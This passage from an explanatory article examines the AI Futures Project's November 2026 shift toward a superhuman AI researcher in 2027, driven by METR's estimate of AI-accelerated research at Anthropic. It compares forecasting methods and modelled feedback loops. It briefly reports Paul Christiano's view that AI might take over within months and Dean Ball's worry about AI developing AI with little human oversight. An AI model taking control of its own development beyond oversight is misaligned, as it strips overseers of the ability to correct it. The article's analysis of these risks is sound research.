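| Growth in software research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
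| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method assumes that progress stays at its recent pace. According to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, AI's taste in the AI Futures Model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Suppose the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median, or about one researcher in 740. An AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would need one year at the 2025 pace to match the best. At twice that pace, it would need six months and become a SAR in March 2027, close to the filtered model's date. An AI that started two standard deviations below the median would take ten months at the doubled pace and become a SAR in July 2027.

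The difference between February and July could come almost entirely from the starting level of taste, which nobody has measured. Lifland and colleagues say the filtered model gives an earlier date for two reasons, this starting level and the model's allowance for further automation.

Each additional ECI point has recently brought a larger increase in uplift. If that trend continues and the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, the ECI method predicts a SAR in December 2027. If AI instead provided no meaningful help until a year ago, the date moves up to July, because all of today's uplift must have appeared within a year, which makes the trend steeper.

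For the automation levels, the group extended Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude does at different levels of independence. In a similar calculation quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

Self-reported uplift gives the latest date, even though employees may exaggerate it. The group thinks that assuming exponential growth might be too cautious for this method. If both are true, the errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger.

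Most of these methods use data from a single company, Anthropic. If its recent progress came partly from catching up with OpenAI, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent methods would be.

### Why the August forecast missed

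Lifland and colleagues considered different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is nearly an Automated Coder (AC).

The explanation matters because the same acceleration can imply different dates for a SAR. If AI's research taste improved faster than forecast, a SAR is close. If automating coding and routine experiments helps research more than forecast, the acceleration could have come early while AI's taste remained poor, and the company would still need people to decide what to work on.

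Faster programming alone probably can't explain METR's figure. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.67x requires researchers to be about 4.7 times as productive. If AI made programming instantaneous and changed nothing else, researchers would become that productive only if programming had taken up 79% of their time, leaving 21% (1/4.7) for everything else.

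Researchers at Anthropic told METR that, besides helping with programming, AI monitors experiments as they run and takes measurements that used to be too much trouble, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports. Some employees give agents ten ideas at once to implement and test. This work could account for much of the missing productivity without requiring AI to have good research taste. It also reduces the need for taste, because a researcher who can test ten ideas with little effort has less need to know beforehand which one is best.

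### Doubting the model or the measurement

METR said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3x. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the part attributable to AI would be about 1.23x. The inputs to the August forecast imply almost the same figure. Greenblatt had estimated that AI made researchers 1.7 times as productive, and Kokotajlo thought the gain in coding uplift was doubling every five months. Applying that growth rate to researchers' productivity gives about 2.0x by early November. If half of progress comes from algorithms, Greenblatt's formula then gives overall progress 1.23 times as fast. The August forecast would therefore be about right if METR's low figure is correct, but badly wrong if its central figure is.

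The right response depends on how often an assessment like METR's gives a high figure by mistake. In this invented example, a forecaster starts out 80% confident in an old model that gives a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x, and 20% confident in a new model that gives it a 40% chance. An assessor then reports at least 1.7x, which happens 80% of the time when the true figure is that high.

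| Chance of a mistaken high report | Confidence in the old model afterwards | Chance that acceleration is really 1.7x or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 100% |
| 5% | 48% | 67% |
| 20% | 67% | 34% |
| 40% | 75% | 20% |

If the assessment can't be mistaken, the forecaster should lose most of their confidence in the old model after a surprisingly high figure. But if one assessment in five would report a high figure by mistake, the old model is still more likely to be right, and the acceleration is probably below 1.7x.

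Filtering the simulations on 1.7x treats METR's estimate as exact, so it corresponds to the first row. A forecaster could instead average the estimate with the August forecast, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the August forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 1.23x with 4% of it above 1.7x. Suppose also METR's estimate is centered on 1.67x, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 1.23x and 2.14x. The combined estimate is then about 1.4x. Filtering on that value would keep more simulations and give a later median.

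According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures Project points out that a public chart supports the 1.9x rise in benchmark progress in METR's estimate, but that there is much less public evidence for AI's 80% share and the 1.7x that follows from it. METR introduced the 80% figure with the words "We guess".

A surprising measurement is more credible when other indicators move in the same direction. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the research and the staff's reports of uplift both rose sharply. At OpenAI, which also uses AI agents heavily, the internal capability index stayed close to the industry's earlier trend. This suggests something changed at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish that AI was the cause.

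On this evidence, the August model probably underestimated how much AI helps research before it can fully automate coding. A forecaster should shift some weight toward models with larger early speedups. But 1.7x is too uncertain to treat as an observation, and forecasters who filter on it should also publish the dates they get with 1.2x and 1.4x.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

Even if METR's central figure is right, AI could have made research faster without starting a runaway process. Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, has a toy model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, where better AI software produces further improvements faster and faster without needing more chips. The one-year figure assumes such a singularity, so the model isn't evidence for one.

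Whether acceleration continues depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, research then progresses 1.46 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. If the next doubling requires 1.3 times as much research progress as the last one, it takes 89% as long (1.3 ÷ 1.46), and acceleration continues. If it requires 1.6 times as much, it takes about 10% longer, and acceleration fades unless the company buys more chips.

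In this example, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling is less than 46% harder than the last. That limit is lower while people still do part of the work. It is higher if new models are better researchers as well as cheaper to run, which would make them worth more than extra copies of the old ones.

Cotra explains why diminishing returns already matter. She estimates that doubling overall progress would at first take a labor uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the doubled pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be around 10x after several months of faster progress, though she is very uncertain about this.

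She gives a reason to expect a slowdown if AI's help stops increasing, but still thinks it more natural to expect better models to speed researchers up further. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

ronbodkin tests the revised forecast by changing one of its assumptions. In this model, research taste has two parts. The first is choosing methods that still work when a company moves from a small experiment to a large one. AI can learn this from repeated feedback, because the large run eventually shows whether the choice was right. The second is knowing whether a better test score means that the model is more useful in the real world, which is much harder to check.

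If both kinds of taste improve at the AI Futures Project's rate of three standard deviations a year, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation a year, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. At the 2025 pace, the slower rate means that an improvement in the second kind takes six years instead of one. The delay is only 20 months because progress in the rest of the model keeps accelerating.

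METR's report measured progress on well-specified tasks, so even if its results are entirely accurate, they don't show which rate is right and are compatible with either date. The slower rate is also ronbodkin's assumption, not a measurement, so the exercise shows how sensitive the forecast is to the rate but doesn't establish that 2029 is a better guess than 2027.

Naam is skeptical of a fast takeoff because the length of real tasks at OpenAI that agents can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than such a takeoff would require. METR measured Anthropic, not OpenAI, so the two findings could both be right.

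In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into making more of itself, from "strong recursion". He thinks people should worry about handing control of AI development to AI with little human oversight, but that it would be a mistake to treat every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, which fits weak recursion.

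The loop has started only if AI's help makes the next improvement in uplift arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. Rising uplift alone doesn't show this, because models were already improving before AI helped much with research, and each better model would have been more useful to researchers anyway.

A repeat of METR's assessment in May 2027 would provide some evidence about how the gain from AI is growing. On the values used for filtering, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.7 between May and November 2026. By May 2027, the acceleration will still be 1.7x if the gain has stopped growing, 2.2x if it has risen by another 0.5, and about 3.5x if it has multiplied by 3.5 again. METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.7x from 2.2x reliably, but they could probably distinguish either from 3.5x.

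### Reactions to the revision

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility.

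His disagreement with the AI Futures Project may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose both would give a SAR in 2027 a 75% chance if METR's central figure is right and 25% if its low figure is. Someone who is 60% confident in the central figure would then put the overall chance at 55%, and someone who is 45% confident would put it at 47.5%. The first would call a SAR in 2027 likely and the second wouldn't, although their forecasts differ by only 7.5 percentage points.

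thezvi's main complaint was that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress all along. There is a logical basis for this. If someone puts a SAR in 2027 at 20% but thinks there is a 70% chance that METR's report will raise that to 50%, their beliefs are inconsistent. The 70% chance of ending up at 50% already contributes 35 percentage points, so they should be at 35% or higher before the report comes out.

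The complaint doesn't quite fit the AI Futures Project, whose model gave such a large acceleration less than a 4% chance. Employees of AI companies have reason to exaggerate, so it was reasonable to wait for an outside assessment. But the companies were publicly describing rapid gains, so a probability below 4% may have been too low.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, went further than the AI Futures Project. According to thezvi, he thinks progress is on course to become very rapid and AI might take over within six to 12 months, and he wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones calls such a short timeline an outlier even among people who worry about extreme AI risks, most of whom think those risks are more likely a few years away.

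Others thought the evidence was too weak for such strong reactions. Hyperdimensional mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The skeptics objected that METR's public report lacked rigor, partly because of its redactions, or that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on computing, which was growing even faster.

Several of the most alarmed people have close connections. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from people who had worked separately. Cotra works at METR, although she didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Greenblatt helped with the modeling for her post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it. Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones.

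### The authors' earlier revisions

The November revision was the latest of several large changes:

| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 | Revised while the group was writing *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one | Smaller speedups before coding is fully automated |
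| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved to November 2027 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | The authors' forecasts for the SAR moved to 2027 | METR's estimate of AI-attributable acceleration |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, in significant part because it expected AI to speed up research less than its older model had predicted in the period before AI could fully automate coding. The November 2026 surprise concerned that early speedup. If METR is right, the group corrected its older model in the wrong direction on this point, and the original scenario was closer to the truth.

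The December revision was still reasonable when the group made it. METR's early 2025 trial had given the group good reason to lower its estimate of uplift, and the old model's error about long-term growth needed correcting whatever happened next.

Press coverage of the delay often missed the reason for it, so readers had little idea of what might reverse it. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributed the later dates to physical limits such as power shortages, slow data center construction and scarce chips. Someone who accepted that explanation would have watched for new power plants and chip factories, although measurements of how much AI helped researchers were more relevant.

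Some critics treated the delay as final. Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo now thought it probably wouldn't come this decade. Kokotajlo was less definite. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him as expecting it "around 2030" and reports that he still saw a lot of uncertainty. In January he gave a median of December 2030, which means roughly even odds of AGI arriving this decade.

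The same caution applies to the latest revision. In November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that a former OpenAI researcher had revised his forecast and that a superhuman researcher might arrive in 2027. The forecast had already moved by years in December 2025 and did so again in November 2026. It could move by years again if Anthropic publishes its data or METR repeats its assessment.

All three revisions in 2026 made the dates earlier. Repeated changes in the same direction may mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence, as thezvi complains. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the record is only weak evidence for that complaint. The size of the changes is more informative. Lifland's median for a SAR moved by about three years in less than three months, mostly because of one report. His earlier forecasts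 had depended heavily on an assumption about early speedups that nobody had been able to test from inside a company.
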